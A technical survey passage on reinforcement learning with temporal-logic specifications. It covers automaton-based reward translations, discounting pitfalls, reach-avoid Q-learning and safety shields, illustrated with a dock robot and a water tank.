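For the dock robot, the automaton for G¬x ∧ GF g is in its marked state exactly when the robot is at the goal, so the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. When action a takes the system from s to s′ and the automaton from q to q′, Q-learning updates one entry in its table:

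Q((s, q), a) ← Q((s, q), a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q((s′, q′), a′) − Q((s, q), a)].

Here r is the reward and the step size α controls how far the estimate moves. This is ordinary Q-learning with the pair (s, q) as the state. Whether the policy with the highest return is also the most likely to satisfy the specification depends on the kind of automaton and on how the learner adds up the rewards.

### Choosing the automaton

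Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt to turn a specification into rewards for model-free learning in 2014. They used deterministic Rabin automata, which can express every omega-regular property. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs, each with a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes that pair's bad transitions only finitely often and its good transitions infinitely often. Sadigh and colleagues built a separate reward function for each pair, which penalizes bad transitions and rewards good ones.

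Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this can fail. In their counterexample, a robot starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid. It must never enter the opposite corner and must eventually stay forever in one of the other two cells. The action "rest" keeps it in place, and "go" moves it to the neighbour in the same row with probability p and otherwise to the neighbour in the same column. Going once and then resting always succeeds. But the two acceptable cells belong to different Rabin pairs, so a learner that uses one pair's rewards rests in only one of them. If it lands in the other, it moves on and may enter the forbidden corner. With p = 0.5, it succeeds with probability 2/3, whichever pair it uses.

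*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* likewise describes the Rabin condition as difficult, if not impossible, to translate into a reward. A Büchi condition avoids the problem because it has only one set of marked states and no penalties. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express every property, so Hahn and colleagues use limit-deterministic ones.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example for FG y, "eventually reach the yellow zone and stay there". The automaton stays in an unmarked state until the agent chooses to jump to the marked state. After the jump, any step outside the yellow zone sends the automaton to a trap. The agent therefore has to decide when it can stay in the zone for good, and Q-learning can learn this decision like any other action.

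A nondeterministic automaton is suitable only if it is good for MDPs, meaning that in every MDP the best acceptance probability in the product equals the best satisfaction probability. An automaton can fail this condition if, for example, it has to guess the result of a coin toss before the toss and accepts only if the guess is right. Every run satisfies the property, because one of the two guesses would have been right, but an agent that must choose in advance succeeds half the time. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that every omega-regular property has an automaton that is good for MDPs, and that suitable limit-deterministic automata are a popular choice.

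### How discounting can favour the wrong policy

Even with the right automaton, discounting can make the learner prefer a policy that is certain to fail. The table shows the expected discounted reward of two policies for the dock robot, starting from the dock.

| Discount factor | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.12 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 6.96 | 19.8 |

Under the fast policy, the robot reaches the goal every three steps until it falls, while under the slow policy it needs five steps on average. At γ = 0.9, the early visits outweigh the later fall, so Q-learning converges to the fast policy, whose satisfaction probability is 0. At γ = 0.99, the slow policy is better.

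The preference changes at about γ = 0.943, but this threshold depends on the risk. If fast leads to the pit with probability p, slow has the higher value only when γ² > 1 − p/(1 − p). At γ = 0.99, the learner prefers fast again if p is below about 2%. If p is one in a million, γ must be above 0.9999995. A designer who doesn't know p can't tell whether a chosen γ is high enough. Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved in their 2021 work on transforming specifications that no translation into discounted rewards preserves the optimal policies for reachability in every MDP.

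A higher discount factor doesn't always help, either. In an example by Voloshin and colleagues, action A always leads to a loop that visits a marked state every second step. Action B leads with probability 0.9 to a marked state where the agent stays forever, and otherwise to a dead end. The values are 1/(1 − γ²) for A and 0.9/(1 − γ) for B, so the learner prefers B whenever γ is above 0.11. (This threshold follows from their formula, although they state that the learner prefers B at every discount factor.) If a coin toss decides whether the agent faces this choice or the dock robot's, no single discount factor gives the right policy for both, because this choice requires γ below 0.11 and the dock robot's requires γ above 0.943.

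Very high discount factors also slow learning. Each round of value iteration multiplies the error by γ, so halving the error takes about 7 rounds at γ = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 1.4 million at 0.9999995.

### Discounting visits instead of time

The Büchi condition requires infinitely many visits to marked states, however far apart they are. Hahn and colleagues therefore proposed in 2018 that each accepting transition lead to a special target state with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. The learner maximises the probability of reaching the target, without discounting time. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1.

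For the dock robot, the slow policy has value 1 for every ζ. The fast policy has value 0.9(1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.9ζ), which is 0.47 at ζ = 0.9 and 0.083 at ζ = 0.99. The learner therefore always chooses the slow policy.

A policy's value is at least its satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final behaviour. The product has finitely many policies that choose one fixed action per state, so every ζ above some threshold gives an optimal policy. If some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, any ζ works.

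Otherwise, the threshold depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the slow action is broken, and the robot can instead take a lift that leads to a safe shuttle service with probability 0.4 and to a dead end otherwise. The lift is the right choice because the fast policy satisfies the specification with probability 0. But at ζ = 0.9 the fast policy has value 0.47, so the learner chooses it. If the risk of a fall were one in a million, the fast policy would have value 0.99 even at ζ = 0.9999.

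How the learner breaks ties between actions also matters. At the dock, waiting and going both have value 1, because the robot can wait one step and still reach the target later. If the learner always breaks the tie in favour of waiting, the robot never leaves the dock. Hahn and colleagues' program therefore chose at random among the actions with the highest value.

They tested the method on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states, and a model checker confirmed the learned probabilities. In one model, the agent chose between a chain that had many accepting transitions but ended in failure and a chain that had no accepting transitions but ended in success. In theory, every ζ below 1 gives the right choice there, but with 20,000 episodes Q-learning could distinguish the chains only when ζ was close to 1.

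A ζ close to 1 delays the reward. At ζ = 0.99, the slow dock robot visits the goal 100 times on average, over about 500 steps, before it reaches the target. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) changes the rewards so that they arrive earlier. The result is equivalent to discounted reward with a biased discount. For example, the agent can receive a reward of 1 − ζ at each accepting transition, with later rewards multiplied by ζ only after such a transition. This gives the same expected value as the original lottery.

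Bozkurt and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme, with one discount factor for marked states and another, much closer to 1, for the rest. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 0.01 at the goal, and a discount factor of 0.99999 elsewhere, the slow policy has a value of 0.996 and the fast one 0.083. Hasanbeig and colleagues also used limit-deterministic automata. When a specification required visiting several places infinitely often, they rewarded each place only once per round.

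Eventual discounting, Voloshin and colleagues' method, gives a reward of 1 at each marked state and discounts only at those states. For the dock robot, its value multiplied by 1 − γ equals Hahn and colleagues' value with ζ = γ. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the loss in satisfaction probability is at most 2 log(1/γ) · O, where O is the largest expected number of visits to marked states on failing runs under any policy. Among deterministic policies for the dock robot, O is 9, so the loss is at most 0.18 at γ = 0.99 and 0.018 at γ = 0.999. If policies may be random, O is infinite, because the expected number of deliveries before a fall grows without limit as the robot's probability of choosing fast approaches zero. The bound is then useless, but restricting it to deterministic policies loses nothing here because one of them is optimal.

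### Discounted LTL

One can also change the specification to make it learnable. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a logic in which each formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each run. If p first holds at step n, "eventually p" has value λⁿ, where λ is a discount factor below 1. If p first fails at step n, "always p" has value 1 − λⁿ. The value of a conjunction is the lower of its two parts' values.

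The main argument for this logic is that, like discounted reward, it has a PAC learning algorithm that needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities. It also favours policies that reach goals sooner and, when failure is unavoidable, policies that delay it. Fixing a time horizon also allows PAC learning, but Alur and colleagues point out that GF p and FG p then both mean that p holds at the last step.

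As with discounted reward, a policy can have a near-optimal value and still satisfy the original specification with probability 0. Suppose the fast action has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the pit. With λ = 0.99, the policy that always goes fast has an expected value of 0.99997 for "never enter the pit", although the robot will certainly fall in eventually. A designer who cares mainly about the next few hundred steps may find that acceptable, but the value doesn't support a claim of permanent safety.

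Discounting can also give contradictory requirements a positive value. "Always p, and eventually not p" is false on every run in ordinary LTL. With λ = 0.99, a run that keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false has a value of about 0.5. A policy that does this must count to 69, and with λ = 0.999 it must count to 693. If all operators share one discount factor, an optimal policy with finite memory always exists, and a reward machine (a finite automaton that outputs rewards) can express the formula exactly. With several discount factors, an optimal policy may need infinite memory.

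### Average reward with memory

Average reward has no discount factor, but rewarding visits to marked states still isn't enough. In Voloshin and colleagues' example, action A earns an average of 0.5 and the risky action B earns 0.9, so the learner still chooses B. The reward must depend on whether the agent will keep visiting marked states rather than how often it visits them.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rewards must also have memory. For example, suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once can spend the rest of time in the same way as a car that never visits, so rewards based only on the current transition give both cars the same average reward.

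Their solution is a reward machine. If the graph is known, the machine selects accepting end components in which each state has exactly one allowed action, and it gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent takes those actions. For the dock robot, these actions are go, slow and return. If the robot waits or chooses fast, it receives no reward from then on. The slow policy therefore has an average reward of 1, while the fast and waiting policies have an average of 0.

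Without the graph, the machine records every transition observed so far and recomputes the components as new transitions appear. An agent that has lost its reward by deviating can regain it after a new transition appears. The translation preserves optimality in every finite MDP, and a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. However, the machine's size is exponential in the number of possible transitions. The dock robot could have up to 24, which allows about 17 million different records.

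To learn the average-reward policy, Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and permits an error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every learned policy is exactly optimal. This doesn't contradict the non-learnability theorem because the user can never tell whether that round has arrived.

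Kazemi and colleagues use average reward for the narrower problem of learning over one uninterrupted lifetime. They require an absolute liveness property, which remains satisfied whatever finite history comes before it, and an MDP in which every state can reach every other, apart from any states that the agent eventually leaves for good. These conditions allow GF g but rule out the dock robot's pit. They use differential Q-learning, which replaces the discounted target with r − r̄ + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where r̄ is a running estimate of the average reward. This algorithm needs to be able to return to every state, which an automaton's trap could prevent, so they design the reward machine to keep the product connected. The method is model-free and converges to an optimal policy without resets, but only if the agent can recover from every mistake.

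### Optimality in the limit for reachability

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) obtains optimality in the limit without converting the specification into rewards. Its algorithm learns a model in stages. In stage k, it assumes that p_min is at least 2⁻ᵏ and aims for an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ with failure probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Early stages may assume too high a p_min, in which case their policies have no guarantee. Once the assumption is true, each stage has a PAC guarantee.

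Only finitely many policies choose one fixed action per state, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the second best. Once the permitted error falls below this gap, any such policy within that error of the best is optimal. The failure probabilities again have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm returns only optimal policies from some stage onwards. This guarantee is stronger than the one for Majumdar and colleagues' method, where the average regret tends to 0 but suboptimal policies can still be used infinitely often.

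Le and colleagues' theorem already gives exactly optimal policies from some round onwards, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as convergence in value only. Their 2026 paper uses the MDP itself to bound when this happens, and adds an implementation. The bound is extremely loose. For a system with four states, two actions per state and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, it guarantees optimal policies only from stage 78, where the proof would require more than 10⁹⁵ simulated runs.

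The experiments were far more encouraging. On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the policies reached their final quality at a median stage of 2. On a model of processes that share resources, the policy was already optimal at stage 2, but the upper and lower bounds on its value began to converge only around stage 16, so a user would not have had evidence that it was optimal until much later.

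### Reach-avoid Q-learning

The methods so far give rewards for accepting. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, instead change the quantity that Q-learning estimates. They consider systems with known target and failure sets, in which each action has a single outcome. Let ℓ(s) be a margin that is at most 0 exactly in the target set, and f(s) one that is above 0 exactly in the failure set. The value of a state satisfies

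V(s) = max{f(s), min{ℓ(s), minₐ V(s′)}},

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a. The minimum records how close the robot can get to the target, and the maximum overrides this if the robot fails on the way. V(s) ≤ 0 means that the robot can reach the target without failing first.

This equation isn't a contraction, which means that repeated updates need not bring different initial estimates together. Hsu and colleagues fix this by mixing in the immediate margins:

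V(s) = γ max{f(s), min{ℓ(s), minₐ V(s′)}} + (1 − γ) max{ℓ(s), f(s)}.

The last term covers the case where the episode ends now, which has probability 1 − γ. For any γ below 1, each update shrinks the largest difference between two estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Tabular Q-learning therefore converges, provided it keeps exploring every state and action and its step sizes decrease suitably.

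The discounted values are conservative. Suppose a robot moves towards a target along a row of cells without obstacles, and the margin is −1 at the target and n at distance n. The robot can reach the target from every cell, but the value is at most 0 only up to distance 3 with γ = 0.9, 13 with γ = 0.99 and 43 with γ = 0.999. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states with values at most 0 never includes a state from which the task is impossible. The set grows with γ and, under mild conditions, approaches the set of all states from which the task is possible as γ approaches 1. A discount factor that is too low therefore makes the robot overcautious, although it could make the robot reckless if the rewards were for visits.

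This proof covers exact values on a finite grid, not neural networks. In the 2021 experiments, Hsu and colleagues compared a network's predictions with what happened when its policy ran. A false success is a state from which the network predicts success but the policy fails.

| System | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with a low turning rate | 7.9% | 2.5% |
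| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game with two cars | 23.3% | 6.7% |

They therefore treat the network as untrusted. Before the robot executes an action proposed by another controller, a supervisor simulates that action followed by the learned policy. If the simulated run reaches the target safely, the robot may take the action. Otherwise, it follows the learned policy, which an earlier simulation has shown to succeed. With an accurate simulator, this check reduced the false-success rate for both cars to 0 by construction, and the false-failure rates were 4.8% and 2.5%.

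The supervisor keeps the target reachable, but it doesn't make the robot go there. A controller could keep the robot circling forever and still pass every check. To enforce progress, the designer would have to hand control to the learned policy after a deadline. The method also doesn't cover what happens after the robot reaches the target, so repeated deliveries need a target from which the robot can safely set out again.

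Simulation is less reliable when there is an opponent. In the pursuit game, an attacking car tries to reach a target before a defending car catches it. Hsu and colleagues took 500 starting positions from which the attacker won against the learned defender, and searched 59,049 action sequences for a better defence. In 33% of cases, they found one that beat the attacker.

### Learning from sparse rewards

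In large environments, an agent may never complete a task by accident, so it never receives a reward to learn from. Voloshin and colleagues use the known automaton to learn more from each trial. The agent's movement doesn't depend on the automaton's state, so they can replay a recorded transition as if the automaton had been in any other state. The agent can then learn from a visit to the second of two goals even if it hadn't reached the first.

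*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) also separates safety from progress. For each automaton state, it extracts a condition that must stay true to avoid the trap and a list of subgoals for making progress. The agent receives the current subgoals as part of its input. When an attempt fails, hindsight experience replay relabels the place the agent reached as its goal, so the attempt still produces a reward.

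ACQL trains two networks. One estimates future reward, and the other estimates the lowest safety margin the robot will ever have. The agent picks the action with the highest reward estimate among those whose safety estimate is above 0. The safety network learns from the target

γ_c min{c, Q_c(s′, a′)} + (1 − γ_c)c,

where c is the current margin, a′ is the policy's next action and γ_c rises towards 1 during training. This is the safety-only counterpart of Hsu and colleagues' update. Manganaris and colleagues prove convergence to the optimal policy for finite MDPs with suitable step sizes, but the proof doesn't cover the networks they used.

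They tested ACQL on a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant" robot, with five million training steps and five random seeds. The table compares ACQL's success rates on the ant with those of the hierarchical Logical Options Framework and a method based on reward machines.

| Task | ACQL | Logical options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
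| One goal, avoiding a region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Two goals, avoiding a region until the first | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated loop, avoiding a region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

For the repeated loop, success meant one complete loop without a violation in 1,000 steps, which is much weaker than looping safely forever. Even so, ACQL failed in more than a fifth of these runs. Both of its additions were necessary. Without hindsight replay, average success over all robots and tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When the safety network predicted a sum of costs instead of the lowest margin, success on the safety tasks fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a robot-arm policy that succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they deployed it on a real arm in a storage cabinet. ACQL is restricted to deterministic Büchi automata, so it can't handle requirements such as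 FG p.

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* does not use an automaton. A predictor network reads the whole history and estimates the probability that the current policy will satisfy the specification. The actor, the network that chooses actions, uses the predictor's internal features as memory. Training needs only a program that can check whether a run satisfied the specification. The actor's updates weight each run by the exponential of its reward to learn more from rare successes.

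In a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to visit several places and avoid others, Actor-Predictor received an average reward of 0.091. CyclER, which rewards progress through the automaton, received 0.072, and Voloshin and colleagues' method received 0.057. Actor-Predictor learned more slowly than the other two because it had no automaton or intermediate rewards. A simple classifier recovered the true automaton state from the predictor's features with 99.6% accuracy.

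The approach also works for some requirements that no finite automaton can express. In a grid world, the agent had to complete one task n times and then another n times, with n as large as possible. Four of five training runs reached n = 9, and the fifth stopped at n = 1. CyclER reached n = 2 with an automaton that had 137 states but could count only to 15. Without the exponential weighting, Actor-Predictor also stopped at n = 1.

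Its optimality theorem assumes that the specification is satisfied once the automaton reaches an accepting state, so it doesn't cover requirements such as GF g. It also assumes that, at any given place, different automaton states have clearly different probabilities of success. This excludes, for example, a robot that must visit both ends of a corridor and is standing in the middle after visiting one of them. Its chance of success may be the same whichever end it has visited, but it needs to go left in one case and right in the other. The assumption is also hard to meet early in training, because an agent that almost never succeeds has a success probability near 0 in every automaton state.

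## Shields that keep a learner safe

Rewards built from a specification change which policy a learner ends up with, but they don't prevent violations during training, because the learner finds out that an action is bad by taking it. A shield is a separate component that restricts or replaces the learner's actions from the first step of training. The designer builds it from advance knowledge of how the system can reach a violation, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how well the learner performs.

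### Building a shield from a safety game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, gave the standard construction. In their running example, a learner opens and closes the inflow valve of a hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The construction has five steps:

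1. Translate the specification into a safety automaton, which reads observations and actions and enters an error state at the first violation. For the tank, it has to record how recently the valve changed.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that lists which observations can follow which actions. It needs no probabilities and can omit whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the heater's energy use. It must include everything the real system can do.
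3. Combine the two into a safety game. In each turn, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction permits, and the system then picks an action. The system loses if the safety automaton ever enters its error state. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Compute the winning region, the states from which the system can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. Start with all safe states, delete every state in which some observation leaves no action that leads to a remaining state, and repeat until nothing changes.
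5. After each observation, allow exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

The repeated deletion in step 4 makes the shield intervene long before an accident. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car near a wall, whose safety depends on its speed as well as its position. Suppose speed is measured in cells per move, and the car can reduce its speed by one before each move. At speed 4, it still travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells before it stops. With five free cells ahead, it will crash on its third move even if it keeps braking, so the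 algorithm deletes this state in the third round.

A shield that observes only positions must store some of them to calculate speeds and accelerations. Cano and colleagues prove that storing k positions, including the current one, is enough to enforce a limit on the k-th derivative of position, and that storing fewer isn't enough in general. On a road with 100 positions, a limit on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, so k = 3) can involve a million histories. The usual construction stores k + 1 positions, which gives 100 million.

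If the dock robot takes the action *fast*, the environment can send it into the pit, so the shield blocks *fast* and allows *wait*, *go*, *slow* and *return*.

The guarantee holds only if the abstraction covers everything the environment can do. For example, if 3 litres per second can flow into the tank instead of 2, the shield still lets the learner open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank can overflow. Once the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the shield allows every action. This is because the system only has to succeed in environments that fit the abstraction, so the construction counts the game as won.

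### Minimal interference

A shield that always forced the same safe action would keep the learner safe but prevent it from learning. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also require minimal interference, so the shield may block an action only if that action could lead to a violation that no later choice of actions can rule out.

The proof considers a second MDP in which every outcome that the abstraction permits has positive probability. If the shield blocks an action, the construction of the game implies that the environment could force a safety violation after that action. Such a violation always shows up after finitely many steps, and in the second MDP those steps have positive probability whatever the learner does. The shield can't distinguish this MDP from the real one, so it has to block the action.

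The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction. If the tank's outflow never actually drops below 0.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless because the level can reach only 98.5 litres, but the shield still blocks it. A more precise abstraction would let the shield allow more actions, but it would be larger and harder to obtain.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

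A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the learner choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

A preemptive shield in effect gives the learner a smaller MDP without the unsafe actions. Q-learning converges if it tries each remaining action infinitely often, and the dock robot can meet this condition without ever choosing *fast*. The learner may need to observe the shield's state as well as the system's. At 50 litres, for example, whether the valve is free to move depends on when it last moved.

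A post-posed shield also works with a finished policy, and the policy's program needn't know that the shield exists. During learning, however, the designer has to decide what the learner should conclude from a replaced action. Suppose the dock robot proposes *fast* and the shield executes *slow*. The learner updates its estimate for *slow* with the reward it received, and Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to update *fast*:

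- The learner can assign a penalty to *fast*. It then learns to avoid the action without ever falling, but nothing guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.
- The learner can give *fast* the same reward as *slow*. The two actions then have the same effect and end up with the same value, so the learner has no reason to prefer *slow*.

In both cases, the shield must stay in place after training. Removing it in the second case would be especially dangerous because the learned values no longer reflect the pit.

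The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. This lets the learner update several estimates in one step. The standard convergence proof still applies if the shield's rule for choosing replacements doesn't change over time. In the 2017 experiments on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrected actions found the best path. Learners that proposed one action at a time or were penalized settled on worse paths.

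### Why limiting each action's risk is not enough

The safety game treats an accident with a one-in-a-billion chance the same as a certain one. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty and the construction gives no shield. In that case, the designer can instead set a limit p on the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

Jansen and colleagues proposed a shield for this setting in 2020, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) call a δ-shield in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. It compares β(s), the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state from the current state s, with the probability of reaching one if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows a if the second probability is at most twice β(s). When β(s) is 0, as in the dock robot's corridor, this rule allows no risk, so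 Heck and colleagues also test a version that limits the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio.

With a limit of 0.1 on the difference, the shield allows *fast*, because one fast move followed by slow ones leads to the pit with probability 0.1. The calculation is the same on every trip, so the shield always allows *fast*, and a robot that always uses it eventually falls with probability 1. Each check assumes that the agent will be careful from the next step on, but nothing enforces this. To prevent the fall, the shield would have to record how much risk the agent has already taken, but a δ-shield has no memory.

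### A violation budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add this record to the state. In their probabilistic shield, a state is a pair (s, q), where q is the violation budget, the probability of violating the specification that the agent may still spend from here on. The run starts with q = p. At each step, the agent chooses an action a and also a new budget α(s′) for every possible next state s′, subject to two conditions:

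- Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) α(s′) ≤ q, so the expected next budget is at most the current one.
- α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′, so the agent can't assign a budget too small for any policy to keep.

Since β is 1 in a bad state, the budget there must be 1.

For the dock robot, β is 0 everywhere except in the pit, and the first condition for *fast* is 0.9 α(g) + 0.1 × 1 ≤ q. With q = 0.1, this forces α(g) = 0, so the robot can make one fast move and must move slowly from then on. With q = 0.19, it can set α(g) = 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, which allows a second fast move. The budget falls by 0.09 rather than 0.1 because the robot takes the second risk only if it survives the first. In general, n fast moves require a budget of 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

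The agent may also randomise, and the first condition then applies to the average over its actions. With a budget of 0.05, the robot can choose *fast* with probability 0.5. It can also go slowly and set the next budget to 0.1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it returns to the dock. With a budget of p, the robot can make at most 10p fast moves on average, however it divides the budget, because each fast move carries a 0.1 risk of a fall.

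The safety theorem states that any policy that obeys these conditions and depends only on the state and the budget reaches a bad state with probability at most p. The expected budget starts at p and never rises. A run that has entered a bad state has a budget of 1, so the probability of having entered one by step n can't exceed the expected budget at step n, which is at most p. This bound holds for every n and therefore for the whole infinite run.

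By the optimality theorem, if β is exact, the best such policy earns as much discounted reward as any policy that keeps the risk within p. The policy needs the budget as memory because the return discounts later rewards while the risk counts all violations equally, so the best safe policy may have to behave differently in the same state at different times.

If the designer has only an upper bound on β, the shield is still safe but may reduce the reward. Suppose the bound for the dock, corridor and goal is 0.01 instead of 0. With p = 0.1, choosing *fast* with probability 1 now requires a budget of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, so the robot can choose it with probability at most about 0.91. As the bound approaches the true β, the achievable reward approaches the optimum, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p (Slater's condition). If p equals the lowest achievable risk, even a slight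 overestimate of β makes it impossible to build the shield.

The method assumes that the designer knows the probabilities of the safety-relevant transitions. The designer doesn't need to know the rewards or details that don't affect safety. For Pacman, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ignored the coins and built a shield from a model with about 100,000 states. If the probabilities are wrong, the safety guarantee can be wrong too. For example, if *fast* leads to the pit with probability 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.1, a robot with a risk budget of 0.19 still makes its two fast moves, but its true risk is 0.36.

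### Which guarantees a shield can combine

When safety must hold with certainty, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues makes every policy safe and never changes a policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues call these properties strong safety and strong permissiveness. They prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield has both properties.

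Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into room 1 or room 2, and each room has a door to the pit and a door to safety. The risk limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous door only in room 1 is safe enough, and so is one that takes it only in room 2. A policy that takes it in both rooms falls with probability 1. The shield's only information is which room the robot entered. Blocking the dangerous door in room 1 interferes with the first policy, and blocking it in room 2 interferes with the second. If the shield blocks neither door, it lets the third policy exceed the risk limit.

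The violation-budget shield avoids this dilemma because the agent must divide its budget before the coin toss. The agent can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, but not 1 to both. The theorem covers shields that observe only the history and the agent's current choice of action, and that have no commitment from the agent about what it would have done elsewhere.

Such shields must assume something about the branches they don't observe. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent acted as safely as possible in all other branches. It never changes a safe policy, but it can let very unsafe ones through. Suppose the risk limit is 0.001, and the dock robot goes slowly on its first ten visits to the corridor and fast on all later ones. Each possible sequence of outcomes from the ten slow visits has a probability of about 0.00098, so the shield counts the later fast moves as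 adding at most 0.00098 to the total risk and allows them all. But the robot also goes fast after every other sequence, so it falls with probability 1.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the other branches are as unsafe as possible. It makes every policy safe, but it blocks the dangerous doors in both rooms, and in the experiments it was as restrictive as a shield that requires safety with certainty.

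Saturated shields lie between these two extremes. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. In the two-room example, one such shield allows the dangerous door only in room 1, and another allows it only in room 2. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist. Their program approaches one by first allowing only the safest actions. It then considers logged choices one at a time and allows each one if even the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the risk limit. The order matters because allowing one choice can add enough risk that allowing another would exceed the limit.

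The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, but it must wait until an episode ends to add anything. If it updated the shield during the episode, it would allow the dangerous door in whichever room the robot entered, which would recreate the unsafe policy.

In one of the tests, an agent that ignored safety delivered goods by drone and crashed with probability 0.24. The risk limit was 0.2.

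| Shield | Crash probability | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain safety | 0 | 21% |
| δ-shield, limit on the difference | 0.24 | 100% |
| Built while running | 0.16 | 54% |
| Built from logs | 0.20 | 66% |
| Built from logs, without memory | 0.05 | 24% |

The δ-shield often had no effect. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, it allowed every action of the agent that ignored safety, and the failure probability was 0.479. The constructed shields work only if the agent repeats itself, because a logged choice is useful only when the same history occurs again. For an agent that acted at random in the drone task, they allowed no more actions than the shield for certain safety (72%), while the version without memory allowed 81%. All of these shields require a complete and correct MDP.

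### Robust shields learned from samples

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues extend the violation budget to systems with unknown probabilities. They replace each probability with a range estimated from samples, and the budget condition must hold for the worst distribution within the ranges:

max_μ Σₛ′ μ(s′) α(s′) ≤ q.

Suppose the data show that *fast* leads to the pit with a probability between 0.07 and 0.13. A robot with a budget of 0.19 must then assume 0.13. After one fast move, its budget is 0.06/0.87 = 0.069. This is too little to choose *fast* again with certainty, but the robot can choose it with probability 0.53. If the true risk of each fast move is 0.1, the robot's overall risk is about 0.15, so it leaves part of its budget unused.

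The shield is safe for the real system if the ranges contain all the true probabilities. The experiments used a 95% confidence level for this, applied to the model as a whole. In the remaining 5% of cases, the shield may be unsafe on every run, and collecting more runs under it won't restore the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on a correct graph or a correct lower bound on the minimum transition probability.

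Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues also bound how much the shield reduces reward. The loss shrinks as the ranges narrow, but one of the bounds depends on the time a run needs to settle, and their general estimate of that time again contains a minimum probability raised to the power of the number of product states.

In the experiments, a simulator supplied the samples, including those of dangerous actions. Without a simulator, the dock robot would fall about 40 times while collecting 400 samples of *fast*, before it had a shield.

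### Recovery with a backup controller

Physical systems have continuous states, and their dynamics are often unknown. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts from a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup controller is running. The learner may take the system outside this region as long as the backup controller can bring it back.

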